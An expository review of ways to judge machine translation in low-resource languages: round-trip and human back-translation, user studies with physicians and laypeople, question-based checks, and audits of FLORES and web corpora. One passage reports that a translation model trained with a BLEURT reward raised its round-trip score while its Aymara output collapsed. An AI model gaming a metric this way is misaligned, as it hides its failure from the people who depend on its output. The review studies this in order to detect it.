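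Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 models on round trips through 29 languages, and separately asked them whether sentences written by linguists were grammatical. Models that translated competently did little better than chance on the grammar task. The best had a Matthews correlation of 0.36, and the most common mistake was accepting an ungrammatical sentence. The linguists deliberately chose difficult sentences, so the models may do better on ordinary ones. Still, a model that doesn't detect bad grammar in Kinyarwanda will translate it into good English, so someone reading only the English won't see the error.

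Saba and Skiena (2025), in *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone*, used the gradual loss to train automatic evaluators. They translated texts back and forth repeatedly, which produced training versions at different distances from the original without anyone having to rate them. The evaluators beat XCOMET at scoring a translation against a human reference and at choosing which of two texts had been through fewer rounds. The second result is less surprising because that task closely resembles the training.

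The method assumes that each round makes the text worse. Usually it does, but a system with a wrong code can repeat the same error every round without losing anything more, so its fifth version may be no worse than its first. An evaluator trained this way learns about damage that accumulates but may learn little about errors that cancel out.

### Training on the round trip

If a round trip can score a translation, a developer can also train a system to improve the score. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, did this with two small NLLB models and 6,000 English sentences. The model writes four translations of a sentence, then four back-translations of each. The reward for a back-translation is its similarity to the original English, measured with chrF++ alone or together with BLEU. Training makes the more successful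 attempts in a group more likely, according to

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

If four attempts receive rewards of 30, 40, 50 and 60, the average is 45 and the standard deviation is 11.2, so their advantages are −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The same model translates in both directions, so the training affects both. The reward doesn't require the intermediate text to be real Aymara, though a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model discourages sudden changes.

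Attia and Fikri therefore checked the forward translations against human references, which the training had not used.

| Forward chrF++, 600-million-parameter model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 28.1 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| Dyula | 18.0 | 22.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 47.6 |
| Russian | 48.8 | 52.8 |

This comparison would have exposed a private code, and in one experiment it exposed a similar problem. When Attia and Fikri used BLEURT, a learned metric, as the reward for Central Aymara, the BLEURT score of the returned English rose while the quality of the Aymara collapsed. Judged by the round trip alone, the training would have seemed to be going well.

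The gains with chrF++ are more believable, but no speaker rated the translations. Some of the improvement probably comes from fixing useless output. In one example, the untrained model answered an English sentence about rheumatic diseases by repeating a Wolof phrase, and the trained model wrote something much closer to the reference. The Wolof reference also borrows medical terms such as "ankylosing", so keeping English words would raise both the reward and the chrF++ score. To check fluency, the team used separate language models to estimate how probable the output was. Probability rose in five languages and fell slightly in Bhojpuri, but it doesn't measure whether the translations kept the meaning.

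The paper's appendix prints Friulian sentences under the heading "Central Aymara", a mistake that anyone who reads Aymara would have spotted. It also shows a case where a round trip works. In the source sentence, the writer keeps dog treats on hand. Translated back into English, the trained model's Friulian reads "I always have the dogs' bells in my hand", so even someone who knows no Friulian can see that something went wrong.

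### When a person translates back

Researchers who translate questionnaires have long used people for both steps. One bilingual person translates the questions, and another, who hasn't seen the originals, translates them back. The researchers compare the two English versions and revise the translation where they differ. The standard reference for this method is a 1970 article on cross-cultural research by the psychologist Richard Brislin.

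Survey methodologists object that back-translation favours literal translations. Suppose an English questionnaire includes the question "Do you feel blue?" The literal Spanish version, "¿Se siente azul?", is about the colour, but a back-translator who knows the English idiom will probably return "Do you feel blue?" A good translation, "¿Se siente triste?", comes back as "Do you feel sad?" and looks like a deviation. A researcher who insists on a close match would choose the version that respondents won't understand. Many methodologists prefer to have several translators review the translated questions together and then test them on respondents.

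Having an independent person do the back-translation affects the four cases differently. True passes remain, and false alarms become rarer because a competent translator introduces fewer errors than a weak system. Wrong codes mostly disappear, since a person reads *ojo derecho* as "right eye" and recognises copied English. Repaired errors may persist, because people are good at working out what a clumsy sentence was meant to say and may silently correct *once al día* just as a machine would. If using a person raised *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 and cut *r* from 0.2 to 0.05 in the earlier example, a sentence that passed would have a 96% chance of being right, up from 86%.

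*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) used human back-translators for Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in and around north-east Nigeria. GPT-4.1 translated English sentences using a dictionary and either a full grammar or 2,001 example sentences from it. A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri did the same task with the dictionary and grammar. Native speakers also translated every sentence.

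Other native speakers then translated both versions back into English. In each of 506 comparisons, a native English speaker chose the back-translation closer in meaning to the original, without knowing which version each came from. Human back-translation caused losses in both versions, so a consistent preference for one should come from the forward translation. For fluency, Kanuri speakers compared the two Kanuri versions without seeing the English.

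| Translator | Type of sentence | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with grammar | General | 21% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 with example sentences | General | 29% | 15% |
| Linguist | General | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 with grammar | Humanitarian | 35% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 with example sentences | Humanitarian | 35% | 9% |

Accuracy here is scaled so that 100% means judges chose the version as often as the native speaker's, which would be half the time. An accuracy of 35% therefore means that the judge preferred GPT-4.1's version in about 18% of pairs. The accuracy figures have standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, so the study can't reliably rank GPT-4.1 and the linguist, though it does show that both were far behind native speakers.

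Some failures were obvious in the English back-translation. Advice to stay away from a person shouting in public came back from GPT-4.1's Kanuri as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed." Human translations also came back with errors. "Toad" became "salamander" in the back-translation of a native speaker's version and "frog" in that of the machine's. Only a Kanuri reader could tell whether the first translator or the back-translator changed the animal, and an agency that required an exact match would have rejected the native speaker's translation.

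Every translator scored lower on fluency than on accuracy. Many of the problems with the Kanuri presumably disappeared when a fluent speaker put it into English. Shaw and colleagues planned for this by testing fluency separately, but an agency that commissions only a back-translation would miss those problems.

Back-translation requires someone who reads both languages, which is what the agency lacked. Rating the output directly would take that person less time. But a back-translation lets the agency see errors for itself, and a translator who hasn't seen the source can't be influenced by its intended meaning. The agency can get more from the same person by asking for a literal back-translation with a note beside anything odd, then showing them the English original. A note that the label reads "eleven" would be more useful than a back-translation that matches the original perfectly.

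## Experiments with people who cannot read the output

A back-translation or a quality score helps an agency only if the person who sees it makes better decisions. Several teams have tested this by giving people translations they couldn't read, along with some kind of feedback, and comparing their decisions with the judgments of bilinguals.

### More confidence, but not better translations

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote messages for translation into Czech or Estonian. Each participant saw screenshots of web forms, such as a hotel's box for special requests, with an English message to convey. They typed the message in their own words, watched the translation appear, and could reword the English until they were satisfied. They then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5.

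The program sometimes added a back-translation, red highlighting on English words that had probably caused errors, a list of paraphrases, or a combination of these. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the translations.

Across 2,486 completed forms, back-translations raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points but did not significantly improve the translations. Participants who saw only a back-translation averaged 4.15 for confidence and 4.24 for translation quality, while those who saw only the highlighting averaged 2.84 and 4.13. Confidence and quality had a correlation of only 0.14 across the experiment, so participants' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their translations.

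When participants who saw only a back-translation reworded their message, the new translation matched their new English better, by 0.33 points on average, but the new English matched the original message less well, by 0.24 points. One participant changed "English" to "English language", which fixed a Czech sentence about teaching a son "Englishman". Another changed "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date", and the Czech then described the card as obsolete.

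Translation quality was already above 4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. The participants also had to produce a message, not decide whether it was safe to send. Feedback that doesn't improve a translation might still stop someone from using a bad one.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested that decision with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from six emergency-department discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. For each sentence, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

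The physicians first made all these decisions without help, then repeated them with one of two randomly assigned aids. Thirty saw quality estimates, and 35 saw back-translations, also by Google Translate.

Three bilingual physicians set the standard by labelling 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate, so the right decision was to hand over the 15 and withhold the 13. The physicians also rated the clinical risk of each translation. They rated nine as carrying at least a moderate risk, including one as life-threatening.

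The quality estimates came from a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The team converted its scores into three descriptions: the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it. To set the cut-offs, they had a bilingual physician assess 125 other sentences, so the estimates still depended on a qualified judge.

### Scoring decisions and confidence together

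Mehandru and colleagues combined each decision with the physician's confidence in it. For S sentences, confidence-weighted accuracy is

CWA = (1/S) Σ ±cᵢ/5,

where cᵢ is the confidence from 1 to 5. The sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. Here is an invented case with three sentences.

| Translation | Decision | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Hand over | 5 | +1.0 |
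| Inadequate | Withhold | 2 | +0.4 |
| Inadequate | Hand over | 4 | −0.8 |

The average is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The study's figures appear to be multiplied by 100, which would make this score 20. If the physician's confidence in the wrong decision had been 1 instead of 4, the score would have been 40.

The measure penalises confident mistakes, but it doesn't fully reward calibration, which means matching confidence to the likelihood of being right. Someone who is right with probability *p* and always reports confidence *c* scores (2*p* − 1)*c*/5 on average, so anyone with *p* above 0.5 does best by reporting 5 every time. A physician who is right 60% of the time would score 12% with a confidence of 3 and 20% with a confidence of 5, even though the decisions would be no better.

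| Group | CWA without help | CWA with help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality estimates (30 physicians) | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Back-translations (35 physicians) | 7.9 | 8.6 |

Only the group with quality estimates improved significantly. The rise is about as large as the one in the 60% example, so these averages alone can't show how much of it came from better decisions rather than greater confidence.

### How the better score went with more dangerous mistakes

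The results looked very different for sentences that could harm a patient.

| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk | Right decisions with back-translations | Right decisions with quality estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
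| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Nearly half of the physicians with quality estimates would have handed over the faulty antibiotic instructions, compared with 6% of those with back-translations.

Both results can be true because each aid helped with a different kind of translation. Physicians with quality estimates scored higher on the adequate translations, and those with back-translations scored higher on the inadequate ones. The estimator gave its best label to 14 translations, 10 of which were adequate. But of the nine translations with at least moderate risk, it gave two the best label and only two the worst, so for seven of the nine, the physician read that the Chinese kept all or most of the meaning.

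A back-translation can show a physician that a drug name or an instruction has become nonsense. It can also introduce errors, which presumably led physicians to withhold some good translations.

An invented pair of physicians shows how this affects the score. Both always report a confidence of 4.

| | Physician with estimates | Physician with back-translations |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate translations handed over (of 15) | 12 | 6 |
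| Inadequate translations withheld (of 13) | 5 | 10 |
| Inadequate translations handed over | 8 | 3 |
| CWA | 17 | 11 |

The first physician has the higher score but gives patients five more bad translations. CWA counts a wrongly withheld sentence about a follow-up appointment the same as a wrong dose. Suppose handing over a bad translation is *k* times as harmful as withholding a good one. The first physician's mistakes then do 8*k* + 3 units of harm and the second's do 3*k* + 9, so the second physician does less harm whenever *k* is above 1.2. For antibiotic doses, *k* is surely far higher.

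The physicians given back-translations caught more of the dangerous errors, but said they would be less confident using their system at work. They averaged 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for those given quality estimates. Seeing the errors may have made them more wary of machine translation altogether.

Because everyone worked without help first, some of the improvement could come from seeing the sentences twice. That can't easily explain the gain from quality estimates, since the other group also saw them twice and barely improved. The small set of sentences is a bigger limitation. The researchers chose many of them for their complexity or ambiguous words, and nearly half of the translations were inadequate, a far higher share than a hospital would normally see.

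### Checking a translation with questions

A reader comparing a source text with its back-translation can easily miss one changed detail. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) breaks the comparison into questions. A language model lists the facts in the English source, and a second program discards any that contradict the source. The model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. A difference between the answers suggests an error.

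For "Take two tablets daily", one question might be "How many tablets should the patient take, and how often?" If the back-translation has "weekly", the two answers are "two tablets daily" and "two tablets weekly", and a reader can see the problem at once. A score can hide the problem, because the answers share two of their three words and so have an F1 score, one of the measures the researchers used, of 0.67.

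The researchers first tested the method on translations with planted errors in Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. Average F1 was 0.82 for spelling mistakes and 0.50 for changes of meaning. The gap was much smaller on real biomedical translations, where F1 was 0.74 for those with only neutral remarks and 0.69 for those with critical errors. The method also had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small".

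They then simulated a user who accepts or rejects translations according to the score. The simulated decisions matched those based on professional annotations in 75.75% of cases, more often than with any other metric tested. But a rule that rejected a translation only when about five or more answers were mismatched reached 74.19%. The program wrote an average of 3.4 questions per translation, so that rule must have accepted almost every translation. Question-answering was therefore hardly better by this measure than accepting nearly everything.

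### A trial with four kinds of feedback

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), by the same team, analysed decisions by 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. They read 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual's review. Five bilingual annotators had judged ten translations safe and ten in need of review.

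As in the physician trial, participants first decided without help. They then saw one of four kinds of feedback: error highlights on the Spanish, a short assessment by a language model, a back-translation, or a table of questions with both sets of answers. Each group of 18 made 360 decisions.

| Feedback | Right without help | Right with help | Unsafe translations caught | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
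|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 36 | 52 |
| Language model's assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 48 | 69 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 26 | 68 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 28 | 68 |

People given the question table were the most accurate, but their group was also the most accurate without help. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points with the table, about the same as the 11.3-point gain with back-translation. This is weak evidence for choosing questions over a plain back-translation, although the questions may help people notice unsafe translations.

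The language model's assessment changed the most decisions, for better and for worse. Participants switched from right to wrong 48 times after reading it, which Ki and colleagues count as over-reliance. Yet they rated the assessment just as helpful as the question table, at 4.39 out of 5. One participant wrote that it "Gave me the answers". A confident explanation is persuasive, and someone who can't read Spanish can't check it independently.

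People can't interpret an error highlight on a word they don't understand. The group that saw highlights improved, but the improvement was not statistically significant. It may partly come from looking at the sentences a second time. The same could be true of the other groups, since nobody made the decisions twice without feedback.

Without help, participants caught 50.9% of the unsafe translations, about as many as they would have by guessing. With the question table, they would still have shared nearly a third of the unsafe translations.

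The conditions also favoured back-translation. The researchers used GPT-4o to plant errors in human translations into Spanish, and Google Translate translated them back. Because no translation system had produced the Spanish, Google Translate could not hide an error by making the same mistake in reverse. This could happen in the physician trial, where Google Translate worked in both directions.

### Relying on a translation without believing it

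People may use a bad translation because they trust it, or because they have no other way to proceed. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors could read the English output but often not the Spanish source. They used short translated messages to retrace a fictional visitor's steps, choosing between two pictures each time.

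People with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when a mistranslation suggested it. In one message, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested the picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct one, a decorated floor. People with no Spanish also failed to notice clumsy English such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument.

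Participants were not especially confident, and those who knew less Spanish were less so. Their confidence didn't differ significantly between good and bad translations. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on the translations because they had no way of checking them. The task partly forced this reliance, because it offered two pictures and no option to ask someone. An agency can give its staff that option by providing a bilingual colleague to call.

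In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 45 participants listen to French sentences, read machine translations into English and choose which sentences to send to a "professional". A program then tried to answer a question from the resulting text. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, minus a deduction for each sentence sent. They lost six points if they failed to send the sentence that caused a wrong answer.

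| Help shown | Right answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Participants who saw highlights got the most right answers but the lowest score, because they often paid to retranslate whatever the program had marked. Some unnecessary reviews might be worth the money to a hospital, but they could use up all the time of a language's only available translator.

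Participants with intermediate or fluent French got better at predicting where the system would fail, but the 13 with only basic French did not, and they increasingly sent more sentences than necessary. Han and colleagues' highlighting program used a correct English version, which nobody would have in practice, so highlights in real use would probably be less accurate.

A person can also misjudge a back-translation when the original is hard to read. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people English texts beside paraphrases prepared in advance and made to look like back-translations from Chinese. Each paraphrase was either loose and easy to read or kept more of the original.

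For simple stories, people rated the faithful version 0.58 points higher than the loose one on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was 0.02, even though the loose version shared far fewer words with the original. The study used only two texts of each kind, and Mao and colleagues tested the loose and faithful versions at different times instead of assigning them at random. Still, an agency should be cautious about asking staff to check back-translations of dense legal or medical prose. Simplifying the English first would make both the translation and the comparison easier.

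### What happens in a low-resource language

All these trials with people used languages with plenty of text or, in the case of Estonian, at least a well-developed translation system. Zouhar and colleagues trained one of their Czech systems on only 5 million sentence pairs to imitate a language with less text, but many low-resource languages have less than a hundredth of that. *AskQE* covered Hindi and Tagalog but without human users.

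Both aids would probably help less in a language such as Fongbe or Yugtun, where quality estimators and back-translation systems are less reliable. The decision also becomes riskier as translations get worse, even if people judge them just as well.

Suppose people share translations at the same rates as the question-table group, which shared 84.8% of the safe ones and 31.3% of the unsafe ones. If 100 of 1,000 translations are unsafe, they share 763 safe and 31 unsafe ones, so about 4% of what they share is unsafe. If 500 are unsafe, they share 424 safe and 157 unsafe ones, and the figure rises to 27%.

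A trial in a low-resource language would need only a few bilinguals to label the translations. Three were enough for the physicians' 28 sentences. *Ouvia* (2026) describes a design for spoken translation in which two people role-play a conversation. The senders, who don't speak the other language, report how much they trust the translation, and one bilingual validator judges it independently.

The closest existing test concerns repairing translations, not deciding whether to trust them. In *The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario*, Hu, Resnik and colleagues (2011) used emergency text messages sent in Haitian Creole after the 2010 earthquake. They recruited 26 English speakers and four Creole speakers in Haiti who knew no English, and connected them through Google Translate.

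The English speakers marked phrases that made no sense, suggested better wordings and voted on them. The program translated their suggestions back into Creole and marked the corresponding words in the original message. The Creole speakers could then rephrase the message, explain a phrase with a picture or a web link, and vote on the suggestions.

Two English speakers compared the results with reference translations and counted a message as correct only if both gave it full marks for meaning. Of 60 fully processed messages in the test set, 15 (25%) were correct in Google's version and 23 (38%) after the repairs. In a second set of 76, the number rose from 18 to 30. These figures leave out most of the messages, because only 207 of the 1,347 loaded into the system received enough suggestions and votes to count as fully processed.

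People who share no language can therefore repair some translations if speakers of the source language can explain what they meant. But more than 60% of the repaired test messages still fell short. Google's Haitian Creole system was also at an early stage, so the initial translations from a modern system would differ in quality. The work was slow, at about 300 words a day, partly because the Creole translation of the project's instructions was sloppy. Hu and colleagues discovered this only after the experiment had started.

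## Audits of the test sets and training text

A bad translation in a test set can go unnoticed for years. If a reference is wrong, a system can lose points on BLEU, chrF or COMET for translating correctly.

Many researchers working on low-resource languages take their references from FLORES, a set of 3,001 English sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. *XQ-MEval* uses FLORES to test metrics and describes its translations as "carefully validated by multiple native speakers".

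### How FLORES is made and checked

*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes how agencies translated the benchmark's sentences into the first 101 languages. The sentences come from 842 articles in Wikimedia's news site, travel guide and collection of children's books. A program checked each translation for the wrong language, an unusual length, copied English and text copied from an online translation engine. Copying from engines was the biggest problem, even though the guidelines forbade it.

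The program used spBLEU to detect copying from translation engines. It flagged a sentence that scored above 50 against one engine's output and at least 20 points lower against another's. If it flagged more than 10% of a language's sentences, the agency had to translate them again.

A second agency then marked the errors and calculated a quality score, which had to reach 90%. The translations for 45 of the 101 languages went back for retranslation, and those for several others never reached 90%.

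For the expansion to 200 languages, *No Language Left Behind* added a trial round of 200 sentences, in which translators and reviewers agreed on spelling and borrowed words. The final review covered a fifth of the sentences. Reviewers normally needed five years' experience as translators, but the project relaxed its requirements where it couldn't find them. For some Arabic varieties, translators adapted the Standard Arabic version, and for those closest to Standard Arabic, reviewers checked only a list of terms.

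The original set, which covered only Nepali and Sinhala, had stricter checks. According to *The FLoRes Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2019), three people rated each translation, and the team rejected any that averaged below 70 out of 100. *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) used a similar method for Emakhuwa and added wrong translations to check that the raters were paying attention. Checks on other additions are much less thorough. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), volunteers translated FLORES sentences into Piedmontese, sometimes summarising a list or dropping details. Human reviewers checked only 102 of the translations.

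### What speakers found when they read it again

For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers review the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and Zulu translations in FLORES. The table covers the dataset's two published parts, "dev" for use during development and "devtest" for reporting results. The edit rate is the number of edits per 100 words of the corrected version.

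| Language and part | Sentences corrected | Edit rate in those sentences | BLEU between old and new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, dev | 63.4% | 19.2 | 72.0 |
| Hausa, devtest | 6.9% | 40.4 | 56.6 |
| Northern Sotho, dev | 6.7% | 22.4 | 68.5 |
| Northern Sotho, devtest | 6.1% | 21.2 | 71.8 |
| Xitsonga, devtest | 8.2% | 20.9 | 73.9 |
| Zulu, dev | 19.1% | 17.2 | 76.3 |
| Zulu, devtest | 22.3% | 23.6 | 70.6 |

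Some corrections fixed spelling, but others changed the meaning. The Zulu version translated Whitehall, the London street, as "white wall". A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth made Nadia both the baby and the patient.

One half of the Hausa set is unlikely to have nine times as many faulty sentences as the other. The devtest corrections were about twice as heavy, so the reviewers may have fixed only the worst sentences there, in which case 6.9% is too low an estimate of the share of faulty devtest sentences.

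Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had one native speaker in each of four languages check the first 50 sentences of the dev part. The FLORES developers had not published the exact formula for their quality score, so the team tried two. The sentence-based score is

(3C + 2m + M) / 3N,

where N is the number of sentences, C the number without errors, m the number with only minor errors and M the number whose worst error is major. A sentence with a critical error earns nothing. The word-based score is

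1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) / number of words.

The score depends heavily on the formula. If every sentence has 21 words and one minor error, the sentence-based score is 67% and the word-based score is 95%.

| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Critical errors | Sentence-based score | Word-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
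| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

The translation into Jinghpaw, a language spoken in northern Myanmar, fails any quality standard. In one source sentence, police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement, to balance the right to protest with the traffic building up. The Jinghpaw version is an instruction to move sideways and to "organize the houses that blocked the way".

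The South Azerbaijani result is less clear. The annotator marked spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences and reported one recurring fault, the lack of an invisible character that separates certain letters. South Azerbaijani spelling varies, so another reader might have accepted many of these sentences.

Each language had only one annotator, so a high error count could reflect a strict annotator or a bad translation. FLORES takes several consecutive sentences from each article, so the 50 sentences come from only about 14 articles, and one careless translator could have produced most of the Jinghpaw errors. Some source sentences are also hard for anyone to translate. Jinghpaw has no accepted term for a pit stop, and it has no native word for spring because the region doesn't have four seasons.

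### How much the errors change a system's score

Neither team rescored translation systems with the corrected references, but the African figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on scores. A system that produced exactly the corrected text would score about 57 BLEU against the old references on the 70 corrected Hausa devtest sentences and 100 on the rest, so its average would fall by about 3 points (0.069 × 43.4). The same calculation gives a loss of about 7 points on the Zulu devtest set and 18 on the Hausa dev set. Real systems match either version less closely, so they would probably lose less.

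Random errors in a test set lower every system's score and may leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking is more likely to be wrong if the references resemble one system's output, or one kind of text, more than another.

Taguchi and colleagues fine-tuned a small NLLB model on Jinghpaw folktales, dictionary examples and filtered web text. Its BLEU score for translation into Jinghpaw fell from 9.7 to 3.9 on FLORES, but rose from 13.1 to 21.2 on 222 lines of dialogue from a Jinghpaw textbook. A developer who tested only on FLORES would have rejected the new version. The FLORES score may have fallen because the references are bad, or because folktales are poor preparation for translating news and travel writing. Scoring both versions against corrected references, or having a Jinghpaw speaker rate the translations, would help to separate the two explanations.

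They also found that a "translation" consisting of the names in the English sentence followed by filler averaged 0.29 BLEU on a scale of 100, too little to affect a comparison between systems.

### Auditing web text without knowing the language

Developers train systems on far more text than anyone could read, mostly collected from the web by programs. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 corpora, each containing one language's share of one of five public collections. In CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, each line pairs a sentence with its supposed translation, while OSCAR and mC4 contain monolingual text. Fifty-one volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages well, labelled up to 100 lines from each corpus.

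| Collection | Corpora checked | Average share of correct lines | Corpora less than half correct | Corpora with no correct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 9 | 0 |

In total, 87 corpora were less than half correct, and 15 had no correct line in the sample. The seven in OSCAR with no correct line had fewer than 100 sentences each, so they were unlikely to mislead anyone. Those in CCAligned were a more serious problem because they included 88,441 supposed sentence pairs for Wolof and 71,253 for Tswana. A developer who only counted pairs would have placed Wolof above the "extremely low-resource" group under Alastruey and colleagues' thresholds, even though nearly all of the Wolof text was not language.

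Averages over all sentences hide errors in the smaller languages. In mC4, 93% of sentences are correct when each corpus is weighted by its size, because most of the text is in a few large languages.

The volunteers didn't know all the languages they checked. To see how much this mattered, Kreutzer and colleagues had people who didn't know a language well repeat some of the speakers' checks. For ten CCAligned corpora, the next table compares how accurately these people separated correct pairs from faulty ones with the accuracy of giving every pair the more common label. Accuracy is measured against the speaker's labels.

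| Corpus, paired with English | Correct pairs | Accuracy of one verdict for all | Non-speaker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 58% | 58% | 91% |
| Chinese, traditional script | 46% | 54% | 81% |
| Chinese, simplified script | 57% | 57% | 79% |
| Afrikaans | 63% | 63% | 77% |
| Yoruba | 35% | 65% | 72% |
| Kurdish | 37% | 63% | 71% |
| Italian | 36% | 64% | 69% |
| Turkish | 45% | 55% | 64% |
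| Bambara | 6% | 94% | 96% |
| Javanese | 5% | 95% | 92% |
| Average | 39% | 67% | 79% |

Kreutzer and colleagues take the non-speakers' 79% score as strong evidence that good labels don't require proficiency. The score is less impressive when compared with giving every pair the same label. The non-speakers' best results include Bambara and Javanese, where rejecting every pair would have scored about as well. In Yoruba, where a third of the pairs were good, rejecting every pair would have scored 65%, and the non-speaker scored 72%.

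Non-speakers were less accurate when they had to name the kind of fault. Their reported average accuracy with six labels is 66%, though the average across the ten corpora in the table is only 54%. Their accuracy on OSCAR was 98%, but there they mainly had to decide whether a text was in the right language, and most of the text was.

Auditors can find some faults without knowing the language. They can recognise a line of product codes and flag Japanese written in Latin letters as suspect. Different numbers or names in a pair of sentences suggest a mismatch, as when "24 March 2018" is paired with "14 Novembro 2018". An auditor can also search for a sentence online and check the language of the website where it appears. In JW300, the missionary collection that Masakhane used, the text labelled as Zambian Sign Language is a copy of the English.

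Related languages are harder for a non-speaker to tell apart. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 is Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, and someone who reads neither could easily miss this. A non-speaker also can't tell whether a sentence is natural, in the right dialect or missing a "not". The audit probably missed some of these faults even where speakers checked the text, because they were told to forgive translation mistakes if most of the meaning survived.

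Software can't easily replace human reviewers. In one audit, removing text that a good language identifier rejected raised the typical share of correct lines in the worst corpora from 14% to 44%, but also discarded 77.5% of the good sentences.

### When the system, the metric and the reference share an error

Text can be in the right language and match its source but still be machine-translated. Kreutzer and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated it indirectly by grouping 6.4 billion web sentences in 90 languages with their translations. On average, a translated sentence belonged to a group covering 4.0 languages in the ten languages with the most text, and 8.6 in the ten with the least.

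Translations in large groups were also worse. A quality-estimation version of COMET gave an average score of 74.5 to sentences that appeared in only two languages and 68.3 to those in eight or more. Many of the widely translated sentences came from undemanding articles, such as tips for new boat owners, which someone had probably written in English and translated by machine to earn advertising money. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine output makes up most of the translated text in lower-resource languages and a large part of all web text in those languages.

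No one labelled the sentences as human or machine-made, and the quality scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The collection may also overstate the share of machine-translated text, because its sentences were matched with LASER, a model that measures how similar sentences in different languages are. LASER rates machine translations about 2.8 points closer to the source than human ones. However, the web pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, and many more languages have free machine translation now, so the share is probably higher today. Languages that no engine supported at the time would not have been affected.

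When a translation engine mistranslates a phrase on thousands of web pages, a crawler collects the pages, and a filter such as LASER keeps them because they match the English closely. A new system trained on these pages learns the mistranslation, and so may the encoder inside a learned metric, which also trains on web text. If the person writing the reference translation starts from the same engine's output, the reference and the new system's output can contain the same error, and the metric can fail to penalize it.

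Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that much of the Hausa text in FLORES came from a translation engine. They found few exact matches with Google Translate's current output but several of the same wrong word choices. The Hausa text translates the name of Planned Parenthood, an American organisation, as *Iyayen Tsararru*, literally "planned parents". Scoring against this reference would penalise a system that left the name in English, as the reviewers did, and reward one that had learned the error.

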